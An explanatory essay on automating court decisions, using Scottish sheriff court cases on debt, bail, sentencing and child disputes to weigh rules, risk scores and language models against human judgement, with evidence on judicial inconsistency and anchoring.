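# Human Judgement and Automated Decision-Making in Courts

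## What do judges and sheriffs decide, and what would it mean to automate it?

Courts settle disputes that the parties could not settle themselves, and they decide what happens to people whom the state accuses of a crime. In one week, a judge may order a borrower to repay a lender, send someone to prison and decide where a child will live. Software can now do some of this work. Decision-support software gives a person a score, summary, draft or recommendation, and the person decides. An automated decision is one with legal effect that software makes without anyone weighing the individual case. How far either can be used depends on the part of judging involved.

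Judging has roughly six parts. The judge manages the case by setting dates, calling for papers and keeping order in the courtroom. She finds the facts, deciding what happened and which witnesses to believe. She chooses the law that governs those facts and works out what its words mean. She then applies it. Where the law allows more than one outcome, she chooses a sentence or a remedy (the order that a winning party gets). Finally, she gives reasons. In practice these parts overlap, and a judge who cannot make the law fit the facts will often reread the law.

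### The office of sheriff

Scottish sheriffs do all of this across nearly every kind of case. A sheriff in Scotland is a legally qualified judge, not a law-enforcement officer as in the United States. The office dates from the 12th century, when the sheriff was the King's local representative in military, financial and judicial matters, according to the Judicial Appointments Board for Scotland's *Sheriff*. The Judiciary of Scotland's *Sheriff Court Judiciary* reports that sheriffs and summary sheriffs, who have a narrower jurisdiction, now sit in 39 courts and deal with the vast majority of Scottish cases. Sheriffs can try any crime except murder, rape and treason. Civil claims worth £100,000 or less must go to the sheriff court, and larger ones can.

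Candidates for sheriff need ten years as a solicitor or advocate (the Scottish counterpart of a barrister), or another judicial post. Under the *Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014*, the First Minister may remove a sheriff only after a tribunal has reported that the person is unfit for office because of inability, neglect of duty or misbehaviour.

In solemn procedure, which is for serious offences, the jury decides only the verdict, as the Judiciary of Scotland's *Sheriffs* explains, while the sheriff rules on the law and passes any sentence. The jurors give no reasons. In summary procedure there is no jury, and the sheriff decides the verdict alone. Tribunals each deal with one field of dispute. A Children's Hearing, for instance, decides whether a child needs compulsory supervision. If the family disputes the facts, a sheriff hears the evidence and decides whether the allegations are true.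 Sheriffs also hear appeals against the Hearing's decisions.

### One day in a sheriff court

The Judicial Appointments Board tells candidates to expect court to start by ten and run until at least four, and to read social work and psychiatric reports beforehand, often on the morning of the case. Much of the writing happens outside court hours. An ordinary day might include an undefended debt claim, a bail application, a sentencing and a dispute over a child.

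**The debt.** A creditor owed £5,000 or less uses simple procedure, which the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Guide to Simple Procedure* describes as speedy, inexpensive and informal. If the debtor doesn't respond by the deadline, the creditor has two weeks to apply for a decision. *When no response/time to pay application has been received*, guidance from the poverty charity CPAG, lists the sheriff's options as dismissing the claim, awarding some or all of it, or, if no award is possible, ordering the parties to come to court. But the litigation solicitor Andrew Foyle reviews three appeal rulings in *Sheriffs’ discretion in undefended cases in the spotlight again* and concludes that a sheriff may refuse an undefended claim only where the court lacks jurisdiction or the order sought is incompetent, meaning the court has no power to make it. The sheriff may not think up defences for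 a debtor who stays silent, so these cases involve almost no fact-finding.

One such claim nonetheless reached three appeal judges. In the Sheriff Appeal Court's *Cabot Financial (UK) Limited against Jordan Walls* (2025), a debt purchaser sued for £1,052.58 of credit card debt, and Mr Walls did not respond. The argument was about expenses, the legal costs that a losing party pays. The rules allow 15 units of £18 for an undefended claim, or £270. They then reduce this by 10%, to £243, and by a further 25%, to £182.25, if the claim is worth between £1,000 and £2,500. Adding the £112 court fee and £4.60 of postage brings the total to £298.85, compared with £386.60 without the reductions.

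The judges disagreed about whether the cuts apply to undefended claims, not about the arithmetic. An earlier appeal ruling had held that they do not, and it bound the summary sheriff who heard the Walls claim. He thought it was wrong, so he used his power to direct a different basis for calculating expenses and arrived at the lower figure anyway. The Sheriff Appeal Court held that he had misused that power, because disagreement with a binding precedent is not a relevant consideration. It then interpreted the rule itself and decided that the cuts do apply, as the summary sheriff had thought. Only £87.75 was at stake, but the court heard the appeal because claimants had registered over 25,000 simple procedure claims in 2023/24.

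The police have brought in a man accused of assault, and the sheriff must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in prison. Under the *Bail and Release from Custody (Scotland) Act 2023*, the court must grant bail unless it finds good reason to refuse. For that, at least one statutory ground must apply. The explanatory note *Changes to the bail test in section 23B of the 1995 Act* lists the grounds: a "substantial risk" that the accused will abscond, offend again or interfere with witnesses, or some other substantial factor that justifies custody. Refusal must also be necessary, either for public safety, which includes the safety of the complainer (the alleged victim), or to prevent a significant risk of prejudice to the interests of justice. The sheriff must first consider whether bail conditions would be enough.

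To decide on bail, the sheriff considers the alleged offence, the likely sentence, the accused man's record and character, and his ties to the community. Since 14 May 2025, the 2023 Act has also required her to give a local authority officer the chance to supply information. Most of what she needs to know has not happened yet, and she has perhaps a few minutes to decide. If she refuses bail, she must explain, among other things, why electronic monitoring would not be enough.

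When someone pleads guilty in a summary case, the sheriff can imprison them for up to 12 months or fine them up to £10,000. Other orders are also available, including community payback, drug treatment and testing, restriction of liberty and compensation, and the choice among them is left to the sheriff. In solemn cases, the maximum prison sentence is five years and the fine has no limit. A sheriff who thinks five years is too short can send the case to the High Court.

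Two separated parents disagree about where their daughter should live and how often she should see the other parent. At a child welfare hearing, the sheriff has to secure a quick resolution and may speak to the daughter to learn her views. That conversation is part of finding the facts, and it can also change which order the sheriff thinks is right.

### Rule, standard and discretion

These four cases contain three kinds of legal instruction, and arguments about automation lean heavily on the difference.

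A rule fixes the outcome from stated facts. The 25% cut in expenses is a rule because there is nothing left to judge once the court knows that it applies and what the claim is worth. A standard leaves the evaluation to the decision-maker. "Substantial risk" in the bail test is a standard because two sheriffs can agree on every fact about the accused and still differ over whether the risk is substantial. Discretion is the power to choose among several lawful outcomes based on the circumstances, as when the sheriff chooses between a fine and community payback for the woman who pleaded guilty. Discretion has limits, as the summary sheriff's decision in the Walls case illustrates. A judge who exercises it on an irrelevant ground makes an error of law, even if the law would have permitted the result.

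A single decision can also involve all three. The rule on expenses allowed discretion to direct otherwise, and its wording had to be interpreted before the amount could be calculated.

### How appeal corrects a sheriff

Appeals from summary criminal cases and from civil cases go to the Sheriff Appeal Court, whose interpretations of the law bind every sheriff in Scotland. Appeals from solemn cases go to the High Court. These appeals depend on written reasons. When someone appeals against a summary sentence, the sheriff must write a report explaining the circumstances and why she chose that sentence. For an appeal against a summary conviction, she sets out the facts she found and the legal questions they raise. A debtor who ignored a claim has a simpler option than an appeal. He can ask the court to recall its decision, according to Citizens Advice's *How to use simple procedure*.

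The appeal court can itself be wrong. The Court of Session's *Cabot Financial UK Limited against Ryan Bell* (2023), also about an undefended debt, concerned what a creditor must lodge to show that it had served the claim by post. Sheriffs had given conflicting answers. The Sheriff Appeal Court required proof of delivery, but the Inner House, the appeal chamber of the Court of Session, reversed that decision. *Are you being served* (2024), a note by the law firm MFMac, explains that a creditor need not look for evidence of receipt unless it has information that service failed. Qualified judges read the same sentence in opposite ways even in small undefended debt cases, which are about the most routine work a court has.

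### Three families of software

**Hand-written rules.** Programmers and lawyers have built legal expert systems since the 1970s. Each stores rules in the form "if A, then B" and uses a program called an inference engine to draw conclusions from the rules and the facts a user enters. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and their colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a logic program. One of its rules, in outline, is that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and a parent was then a British citizen or settled there. The user can trace every step of the derivation, but someone still has to establish the facts before entering them and decide what "settled" means.

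Calculating the expenses in the Walls case would take a few lines of code. A programmer who wrote them before May 2025 would have followed the earlier ruling and left out the cuts, and the program would have set expenses too high in every undefended claim it processed until someone appealed. Someone still has to interpret the law in such a system, but they do it once, in advance, and may not be a judge.

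**Statistical scores.** Here nobody writes the rule that links facts to outcome. An analyst takes records of past defendants, with facts such as age and previous convictions, and with what happened afterwards: whether each one missed court, say, or reoffended. A fitting procedure then finds the weights that best link the facts to the outcomes. In one common form, logistic regression, the estimated probability is

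p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each x is a recorded fact and each b its weight. To take invented numbers, let a be −2 and let each earlier missed court date add 0.5. A defendant with no missed dates gets a probability of about 12%, and one with two missed dates about 27%. A number or category of this kind, computed from recorded facts, is a risk score. The best-known example is COMPAS, which courts in the United States have used to estimate the chance of reoffending; Strikaitė-Latušinskaja (2025), in *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, notes that critics accuse it of racial bias and a lack of transparency. Whether 27% is a "substantial risk" is a separate question. The fitted weights do not settle it, so a person has to draw the line, either in each case or once for all of them.

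A **language model** is an AI system that developers train on a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until it is good at predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and further training steers it towards following instructions. Given the papers in a case, it can produce a summary, an analysis or a whole draft judgment. It accepts ordinary prose, so nobody has to enter the details of the case into a form first. However, a lawyer has no list of rules or weights to read to see why the model produced particular wording, and the text may contain a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case or passage that does not exist.

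A court could combine the three. For example, a language model might extract the value of a claim from the papers, and a hand-written rule might then do the calculation.

### From clerical help to a binding decision

Each kind of software can do more or less of the judge's job. For the man who wants bail, the steps look like this.

1. Clerical help: software transcribes the hearing or translates for the accused.
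2. Research: it searches for statutes and earlier rulings on "substantial risk".
3. Summary: it condenses the social work report and the criminal record to a page.
4. Recommendation: it gives a risk score, or proposes that the sheriff refuse bail.
5. Draft: it writes the order and the reasons, and the sheriff edits and signs them.
6. Binding decision: it issues the order, and no person weighs the case.

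Most of the dispute concerns the middle steps, from summary to draft. Few people object in principle to machine transcription, though a bad transcript can do real damage. The issue is clearer when a machine decides alone, and on Strikaitė-Latušinskaja's reading, European law leaves little room for that. She sorts the uses of AI in courts into two models, support for the judge and replacement of the judge. This division helps establish who is legally responsible, but it is less useful for the accused, because a one-page summary, a score and a finished draft all count as support yet leave very different amounts of the decision to the sheriff.

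Strikaitė-Latušinskaja points out that many judges, especially in appellate courts, already start from a draft that a legal assistant prepared, and she sees AI drafts in much the same light. But her examples show that tools meant to support judges can also put pressure on them. In China, she reports, a court system issues an "abnormal judgment warning" when a ruling departs from earlier cases. The judge still decides, but now has a reason to conform. In the bail case, the accused cannot tell from the signed order whether the sheriff read the social work report or only the summary.

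## Why might the particulars of a case resist automation?

A one-page summary of a social work report has to leave things out, and a common fear about software in court is that it will leave out whatever makes a case unusual. Lawyers tend to object simply that every case is different, but this objection contains at least five arguments. General rules give wrong results in cases nobody foresaw. Legal terms have unclear boundaries. Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. The values a court weighs have no agreed common scale. A statistic about a group does not settle what one member of it deserves. These arguments apply to different kinds of software, and some are stronger than others.

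### Rules that misfire

The oldest argument comes from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which describes equity as a kind of justice that corrects the law. A law has to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is right every time, so the lawmaker provides for the usual case and accepts that a few will be decided wrongly. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the lawmaker. He argues that an unforeseen case should be decided as the lawmaker would have decided it had he known of it. He compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

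In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that legislators have to use broad words because a lifetime would be too short to list every kind and size of weapon. Suppose a man with nothing on his hand but a ring hits somebody. Under the broad wording he is guilty of a crime, but Aristotle thinks he is really innocent of it, and a court needs equity to reach that result. This problem is clearest in a hand-written program. If its weapons rule covers any metal on the hand, it will convict everyone who punches somebody while wearing a ring.

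But Aristotle wanted to limit judges' discretion. The *Rhetoric* opens with the advice that well-drawn laws should settle as much as they can and leave as little as possible to judges. Aristotle argues that it is easier to find a few sensible lawmakers than many sensible judges, and that lawmakers have time to think, whereas courts decide at short notice. His most important reason is that a lawmaker deals with future cases in general, while a judge faces particular people and may let friendship, hatred or self-interest affect his judgement. These arguments would apply equally well to rules in code. Aristotle does leave judges to decide whether something has happened or will happen, since no lawmaker can foresee that. By this division, the sheriff should decide whether the accused will come back to court but need not do the arithmetic of expenses.

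Equity is also narrower than a power to do whatever seems fair, because a judge must decide as the lawmaker would have wanted. Any power to depart from a rule can be misused, as the summary sheriff's power was in the Walls case.

So the argument supports allowing departures from the rule, but it does not show that a person must apply the rule in every case, since by Aristotle's own account the rule is right most of the time. The difficulty is noticing when a case is an exception. A program can pass a debt claim to a sheriff whenever the debtor objects, but a debtor who never replies gives nobody a reason to check whether his case is one. A sheriff would do little better there, because she is not allowed to think up defences for him.

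### Words with unsettled edges

Suppose that a rule forbids taking a vehicle into the park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, thought it obvious that the rule keeps out cars. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder to classify. He argued that general words need a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them, but that around this core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard one and lack others. Lawyers now usually call this open texture, a name that Hart adopted later. New inventions that he could not have had in mind, such as the electric scooter, keep adding to the penumbra.

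Hart argues that the rule does not logically determine how to classify roller skates, and neither do the facts. Whoever classifies them "must make a decision which is not dictated to him" and take responsibility for its practical consequences. Software can still produce an answer, but a programmer who enters "roller skates: permitted" has made that decision for every skater, possibly without noticing that there was anything to decide.

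Learning from earlier rulings does not remove the need to decide what a rule covers. Teaching notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law* (2020) describe critics' fears about a judge who relies only on features that past cases share. If every past case concerned something that had four wheels, travelled on land and could carry a person, such a judge would count wheelchairs as vehicles but not helicopters. A statistical classifier fitted to the same cases could easily arrive at the same absurd test. According to the notes, Hart replied partly that the critics exaggerate, because doubt at the edges of a rule does not make most of its applications doubtful. If he was right, machines can apply a good deal of law safely, or at least as safely as clerks can.

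The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller denied that a rule's wording settles even the seemingly clear cases. He imagined citizens wanting to put up a truck in perfect working order as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought it far from clear that the rule excludes it, because that depends on the rule's purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller had little objection to Hart's "penumbra" of borderline cases and was attacking the idea that language can fix a core of clear ones. Fuller took Hart to mean that interpreting a rule is largely a matter of finding which things a single word refers to.

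The disagreement between Hart and Fuller affects how many cases a court could safely automate. On Hart's view, a program needs help with the doubtful cases. On Fuller's, any case might be an exception, like a truck mounted as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles, and recognising an exception requires some grasp of the rule's purpose. Such memorials are rare, though, and people usually apply for permission to install them. Fuller's example is therefore a good reason to let people contest the easy cases, but a weaker reason to have a judge work through all of them.

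The bail test poses the same kind of problem, because someone has to decide how much risk is "substantial". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk assessment, that a lower threshold flags more of the people who will reoffend but also more of those who won't, and they ask whether it should be lower for violent crimes.

### Facts that nobody listed

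Aristotle's remark about weapons has a modern version, which concerns the inputs of a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set it out in a simple notation. Let Y be the thing to predict, such as whether the accused will miss court. Let X stand for the recorded facts: age, charges, criminal history and the like. Let U stand for unrecorded facts, which the judge can learn of but which are not among the tool's inputs, for instance that the accused has shown remorse or has a gang tattoo. And let ε stand for irrelevant cues, such as the judge's own tiredness. Then

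tool's prediction of Y = f(X)

judge's prediction of Y = g(X, U, ε)

where f and g are the ways in which the tool and the judge turn information into a forecast.

A judge may know facts about a case that a risk-scoring tool lacks, but her predictions also contain random error, and she may weigh even the recorded facts differently from one case to the next. She predicts better than the tool only if the extra facts improve her predictions more than the error and inconsistency worsen them. People who object to risk scores usually consider only the extra facts. The tool's list of recorded facts is usually short, and an agency could lengthen it by paying someone to collect more, but it cannot collect a fact that nobody has thought of yet.

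The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a rare but decisive fact that a formula omits in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts, with good reason, that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would now disregard the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because hardly anybody in the data had one. Meehl spent much of his career defending formulas against human judgement, which makes this concession more persuasive.

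### Two men with one score

In an invented bail case, Reid and Shaw come before the sheriff accused of similar assaults. Both are 24, both have two previous convictions, and each missed one court date last year. A risk score based only on those facts must give both the same chance of missing court, in this case 30%. Reid has no explanation for the date he missed. Shaw was in hospital with a burst appendix, and his solicitor hands over the discharge letter.

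Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, has a convenient form for this:

odds after the new fact = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% risk is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how common the new fact is among people who miss court divided by how common it is among people who turn up, counting only people with the same recorded facts as Shaw. Suppose a hospital letter is 0.3 times as common among those who miss court as among those who turn up. The new odds are 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.129. Turning the odds back into a probability gives 0.129 / 1.129, or about 11%.

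The tool's figure of 30% is still right for everyone with this record taken together. If one in a hundred of them has a hospital letter, as Shaw does, the risk for the other ninety-nine is 30.2%. Reid's figure therefore barely changes, while Shaw's falls by more than half.

But the 0.3 is invented, as Shaw is, and a court would struggle to replace it with a measured figure. Suppose the records contain 200 earlier defendants with the same facts, of whom 60 missed court and 140 attended. A clerk goes through the paper files and finds that two of the 200 had a hospital letter. There are only three possible results for those two: neither missed court, one did, or both did.

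| What those two people did | Estimated likelihood ratio | Shaw's estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both attended | (0/60) ÷ (2/140) = 0 | 0% |
| One attended, one missed court | (1/60) ÷ (1/140) = 2.33 | 50% |
| Both missed court | (2/60) ÷ (0/140), which is infinite | 100% |

None of these is close to 0.3. If the true risk for someone with a hospital letter is 11%, there is a 79% chance that both people attended, and it would then look from the records as if people with letters never miss court. But there would also be a 49% chance of both attending if the letter made no difference. When neither of two people misses court, a conventional 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0% to 84%. Estimating an 11% risk to within five percentage points would take about 155 people with hospital letters. If two in every 200 defendants with Shaw's record have such a letter, finding 155 would take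 about 15,500 defendants with that record.

A statistician would reply that the other defendants need not have the same record. She could assume that a hospital letter changes the odds by the same factor for everybody, as a basic logistic regression does, and estimate that factor from all the defendants in the country. Among 100,000 defendants there might be 1,000 letters, which is enough for the estimate. That would probably work for hospital letters. But another defendant might have missed court because of his mother's funeral, because he was in a police cell in a different town, or because the summons went to his old address. Each of these excuses is rarer than a hospital stay, and the list has no obvious end. The statistician could group them all as "good excuse", but someone would have to decide which excuses are good, and that is another classification of the kind Hart described.

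The sheriff has no better data than the statistician, but she knows, as most adults do, that a burst appendix is unlikely to happen twice and that a man in a hospital bed was not avoiding court. She can therefore tell that Shaw's risk should be lower, but not by how much. A likelihood ratio of 0.1 would put it at 4%, and a ratio of 0.8 at about 26%.

### Too many broken legs

Meehl added a warning to his example: people who are free to depart from a formula see broken legs far too often. In the bail case, suppose the sheriff hears a touching explanation from half of all the defendants with this record and lowers her estimate of each one's risk to 11%. The whole group still misses court 30% of the time, so if 11% is right for that half, the risk for the other half must be 49%. If she leaves the other half at 30%, her estimates average about 21%, nearly a third too low. Genuine exceptions of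 this sort must be rare, because an analyst would have seen enough common ones to include them in the formula.

A large body of evidence supports the warning. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) collected 136 studies that compared human forecasts with mechanical ones on matters such as medical diagnosis, success in training and parole violation. They counted the two methods as roughly equal unless the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the human did better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. In most of the studies the human had all the facts used in the formula and some others, and in none did the formula have more. If unrecorded facts were as valuable as people tend to think, the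 human forecasters should have done better far more often.

In a 1943 study by Sarbin that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's school grades. The counsellors had both of these, along with an interviewer's notes, further tests, an eight-page form that covered hobbies and the books in the student's home, and their own interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

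These results do not refute the example of Shaw's letter. Few of the forecasters were judges, and the studies compared each person's whole forecast with the formula's. They did not test a sheriff who followed the score except when someone handed her a hospital letter, and she might well beat the formula. Field studies of judges who override risk scores come closer to testing this. In one that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Angelova and colleagues searched the case reports for facts that the tool had not used. The judges who beat the tool were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while those who did worse tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The sample was only 62 judges, but the finding suggests that skilled and unskilled judges can treat different things as U, and that some of what unskilled judges treat as U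 is really ε.

A fact should therefore count as a broken leg only if the court can verify it, there is a reason apart from the judge's feeling about this accused to think that it changes the risk, and the formula has not already taken account of it, perhaps through some other input. A discharge letter does well on all three criteria, unlike an apologetic manner in the dock.

### Values without a common scale

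Even a perfect forecast would leave the sheriff with a choice. If she keeps Shaw in custody and he would have come back, he has lost weeks of liberty and perhaps a job for nothing. If she releases him and he vanishes, the complainer may never see a trial. There is a simple formula for the point at which custody becomes the lesser harm. Let k be the harm of detaining someone who would have attended, divided by the harm of releasing someone who then misses court. Custody does less expected harm when the risk is above

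k / (1 + k)

If a needless detention is as bad as a missed trial, k is 1 and the threshold for detention is 50%, so both men are released. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%, so Reid is detained and Shaw is released. If it is a ninth as bad, the threshold is 10% and both are detained. The real bail test is more complicated, but any version that a machine could apply would need a number that serves the same purpose as k.

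Nobody has agreed on that figure, and some philosophers think there may be none to find. Their argument works better with the separated parents whose dispute the sheriff must also decide. Suppose she compares two arrangements for the daughter, one that keeps her settled in a single home and one that gives her much more time with her father, and thinks neither is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to one, such as a school run ten minutes shorter, would make it the better choice, but usually it doesn't. So neither arrangement is better, and they aren't equal either. Any two numbers are either equal or one is greater, so no scoring system can represent her view. A program that adds up weighted factors has to set an exchange rate between stability and time with a father, whether or not one exists.

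The sheriff has no exchange rate either, but she will still make an order by the end of the hearing. Sentencing courts likewise express very different considerations in months of imprisonment. So the argument doesn't show that judges have an answer that machines lack. Judges also disagree with one another, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret some differences in their severity as differences over which error is worse. A legislature that fixed k would at least make the choice in public and make it the same for every court. But it would also be making a general rule in advance, with the drawback that Aristotle described.

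The argument does establish that somebody chooses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2025), Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", which holds that people can move value judgements between stages of a decision or between people, but cannot get rid of them. They are writing about language models and the American constitution, and they acknowledge that the comparison with physics is rough. The idea applies at least as well to bail. A sheriff who relies on a tool's "high risk" label has adopted the value of k that the designer's cut-off implies, and she may never have seen that value.

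### The class and the person

The last argument, about fairness to the individual, comes from Buckland, a politician who has also sat as a part-time criminal judge in England. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, he objects that algorithms which work from correlations conflict with a basic principle of criminal procedure. Under that principle, a case against someone should rest on facts about that person, not on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

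The principle is most persuasive when the question is guilt. If a stadium holds 1,000 spectators but the organisers sold only 100 tickets, the chance that any given spectator climbed the fence is 90%. Many civil claims succeed on weaker evidence, yet hardly anyone would order a man picked at random from the crowd to pay damages on that figure alone. One common explanation is that the figure would be the same if he had bought a ticket. A witness's report of seeing him on the fence is different, because an honest and careful witness would probably not have made it if he had come in through the gate. Better data would not help, because even a statistic showing 999 fence-climbers out of 1,000 would have no connection to what this man did.

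In sentencing, how much punishment someone deserves depends on what they did and how far they were to blame. A risk score instead estimates what they will do, based on what others have done. The two can conflict. For example, youth tends to raise a risk score, but courts commonly treat it as a reason for leniency.

The principle is harder to apply to bail, because the law requires the court to consider risk, and any forecast about an individual relies on information about other people. The sheriff's own forecast does too. She finds Shaw's letter reassuring because people with a medical reason for one absence mostly turn up the next time, which is a generalisation about a smaller class than the one the tool used. The 0.3 in the calculation is also a statistic about other people. Rejecting all such reasoning would mean rejecting the hospital letter as well as the score.

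The argument therefore limits what a court may use a statistic for. It is a strong objection to inferring guilt from group membership, and to lengthening a sentence because of a risk score, as though the score measured blame. It is a much weaker objection when the court needs to predict what will probably happen. Because the argument is about evidence, a human judge who convicted the spectator on the 90% figure would commit the same wrong as a machine.

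### Software that reads the file

Shaw's letter was a problem because the risk score had no variable for it, but a language model doesn't need one. A court could give the model the criminal record, the social work report, the solicitor's written submissions and the letter, and ask how the letter bears on the risk. Coan and Surden note that AI systems could do little of this until about 2022. In the notation above, much of what was in U is now in X.

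Language models do most to weaken the argument that nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand, because they can deal with each fact as it comes up, including funerals and wrong addresses. The shortage of past cases also matters less than it did. A model trained on a vast amount of text can learn that appendicitis rarely recurs, and so can move the risk in the right direction without a table of 200 defendants. But if it reports a risk of 11%, nobody has measured that figure. Like the sheriff, the model may lower the risk too readily, and solicitors will offer as many exceptional circumstances as will lower the figure. Only a comparison of many such forecasts with what the defendants then did could show whether it does this.

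Language models also weaken the argument from equity. A person can ask a model Aristotle's question directly: what would the lawmaker have said about a man with a ring? The model may well spot a misfire that a hand-written program would miss, but giving it more text to read does not settle whether it should have the authority to set the rule aside. A model can also write decent arguments on both sides of the memorial truck case, but someone still has to choose between them and answer for the choice. The framing of the question can also influence which side the model takes. When Coan and Surden put two constitutional disputes to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have long since replaced, both reversed their answers every time they were given a standard counterargument.

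There is still no common scale, because no document in the file contains the value of k. The argument from desert also mostly holds. A model that reasons from the evidence about this accused does what Buckland asks for, and his objection applies to it less than to a risk score. But if the court treats a percentage from the model as a measure of what the accused deserves, Buckland's objection applies in full.

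A case may also depend on facts that never reach the file. Buckland explains judgement with the story of King Solomon. Two women each claimed to be the mother of the same child, and Solomon proposed to cut the child in two. One woman agreed, while the other begged him to give the child to her rival, and Solomon could then tell which was the mother. No one could have given him this evidence beforehand, because the women were responding to his proposal.

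Sheriffs do this in less dramatic ways, by asking the accused why he missed his last hearing or by talking to a daughter away from her parents. A language model could in principle ask questions too, but it would need a role in the hearing that allowed it to, and people willing to answer it truthfully. A model that only receives papers depends on someone else having asked. If nobody had asked Shaw about the date he missed, the file would have held only his age, charge and record, and 30% would have been a reasonable estimate.

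## How accurate and consistent are human judges?

Suppose one sheriff refuses bail in 20% of her cases and a colleague refuses it in 40%. The colleague may get more people with long records, or she may be less lenient. Even if both put Reid's risk at 30%, one could send him to prison and the other could let him go home, without either misjudging him, because they weigh a needless detention against a missed trial differently. One of them may also be making errors, by misreading the risk or letting something irrelevant, such as her own tiredness, affect her decision.

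Judges are supposed to respond to real differences between cases. Differences in leniency between judges are harder to classify. The law deliberately leaves some leniency to the judge, but Reid could fairly complain that his liberty depended on which judge was on the rota. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. It includes inconsistent errors and any differences in leniency that the law did not intend.

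Judges' refusal rates can differ because of their cases, their own tendencies or irrelevant factors. To separate these causes, researchers give many judges the same file, compare judges who are randomly assigned cases, or change an irrelevant detail and check whether the decision changes. These methods mostly measure consistency. Accuracy is harder to study because some decisions can't be checked against an outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that researchers can check a forecast that someone will miss a court date, but have no similar way to check whether an amount of damages is right.

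### Like cases before different judges

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews experiments in which experienced judges read identical case files. The files included witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant passages of the penal code, and the judges rated them realistic and complete. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison for one shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years for a rape case. Differences between cases cannot explain these ranges, because the judges for each case read the same file. But their decisions had no real consequences and they never saw the witnesses, so they may have taken less care than they would in court.

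Real asylum decisions vary at least as much. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017), a review of research on judges, cites a 2007 study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues in which some American immigration judges granted asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never did. In the study's best-known example, one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same court granted it to 88%.

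The courts assigned these cases at random, which makes this comparison much fairer than one between cities such as Miami and New York. Over many cases, random assignment gives each judge about the same mix of strong and weak claims, even when their strength depends on facts that nobody recorded. A large gap in grant rates must then come from the judges or from what happens in their courtrooms.

It still takes a lot of cases to be sure that two judges differ. If the two sheriffs with refusal rates of 20% and 40% had received 50 random cases each, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about plus or minus 18 points. With 500 cases each, it would be about 5.5. The judges with the highest and lowest rates in a large court will also look further apart than they really are, because rates that chance has pushed up or down are more likely to be the highest or lowest.

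The rates also don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same person. If the sheriff who refused 20% and the sheriff who refused 40% both saw the same 100 accused, they would disagree about at least 20 of them, and about as many as 60 if they refused entirely different people. Two sheriffs who each refused 30% would have identical rates but could also disagree about 60 people. Comparing the rates of randomly assigned judges therefore tends to understate noise. It also cannot show which judge is right. The Miami judge who granted 88% may have been too trusting, or the one who granted 5% too suspicious, or both may have been wrong about different people.

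Researchers can sometimes find evidence of racial bias by comparing how much each judge's sentences differ by race. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study by Abrams and colleagues of criminal courts in Cook County, Illinois, where judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white ones. That gap alone does not prove bias, because the two groups might have differed in ways the data did not record. But the courts assigned cases at random, so any such differences should have been about the same for every judge. Some judges had a much bigger racial gap than others, so at least some of them were probably treating race differently.

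Even then, lawyers may behave differently before different judges. In one set of racial harassment cases in the review, plaintiffs won 42.2% of the time before African-American judges, 20.6% before white judges and 15.6% before Hispanic judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that litigants might present such cases differently to an African-American judge, which would explain some of the difference. They also warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings. Many cases are straightforward, appeal courts are usually unanimous, and no study gives a usable estimate of how often bias or misjudgement changes a decision.

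### Numbers that should not matter

If a number unrelated to the case changes a judge's sentence, neither the judge's leniency nor the facts can explain the change. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People who have just considered a number tend to give estimates that are too close to it. In the standard demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen the higher number gave higher estimates.

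A prosecutor's sentencing demand is a natural anchor, and analyses of court files find that sentences follow demands closely. This is weak evidence of bias, because prosecutors ask for more in worse cases. To avoid this problem, researchers assigned the demand at random. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and asked for either 34 months or 12 for the same crime. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, more than a third of the 22-month difference between the demands, even though the student had no legal expertise.

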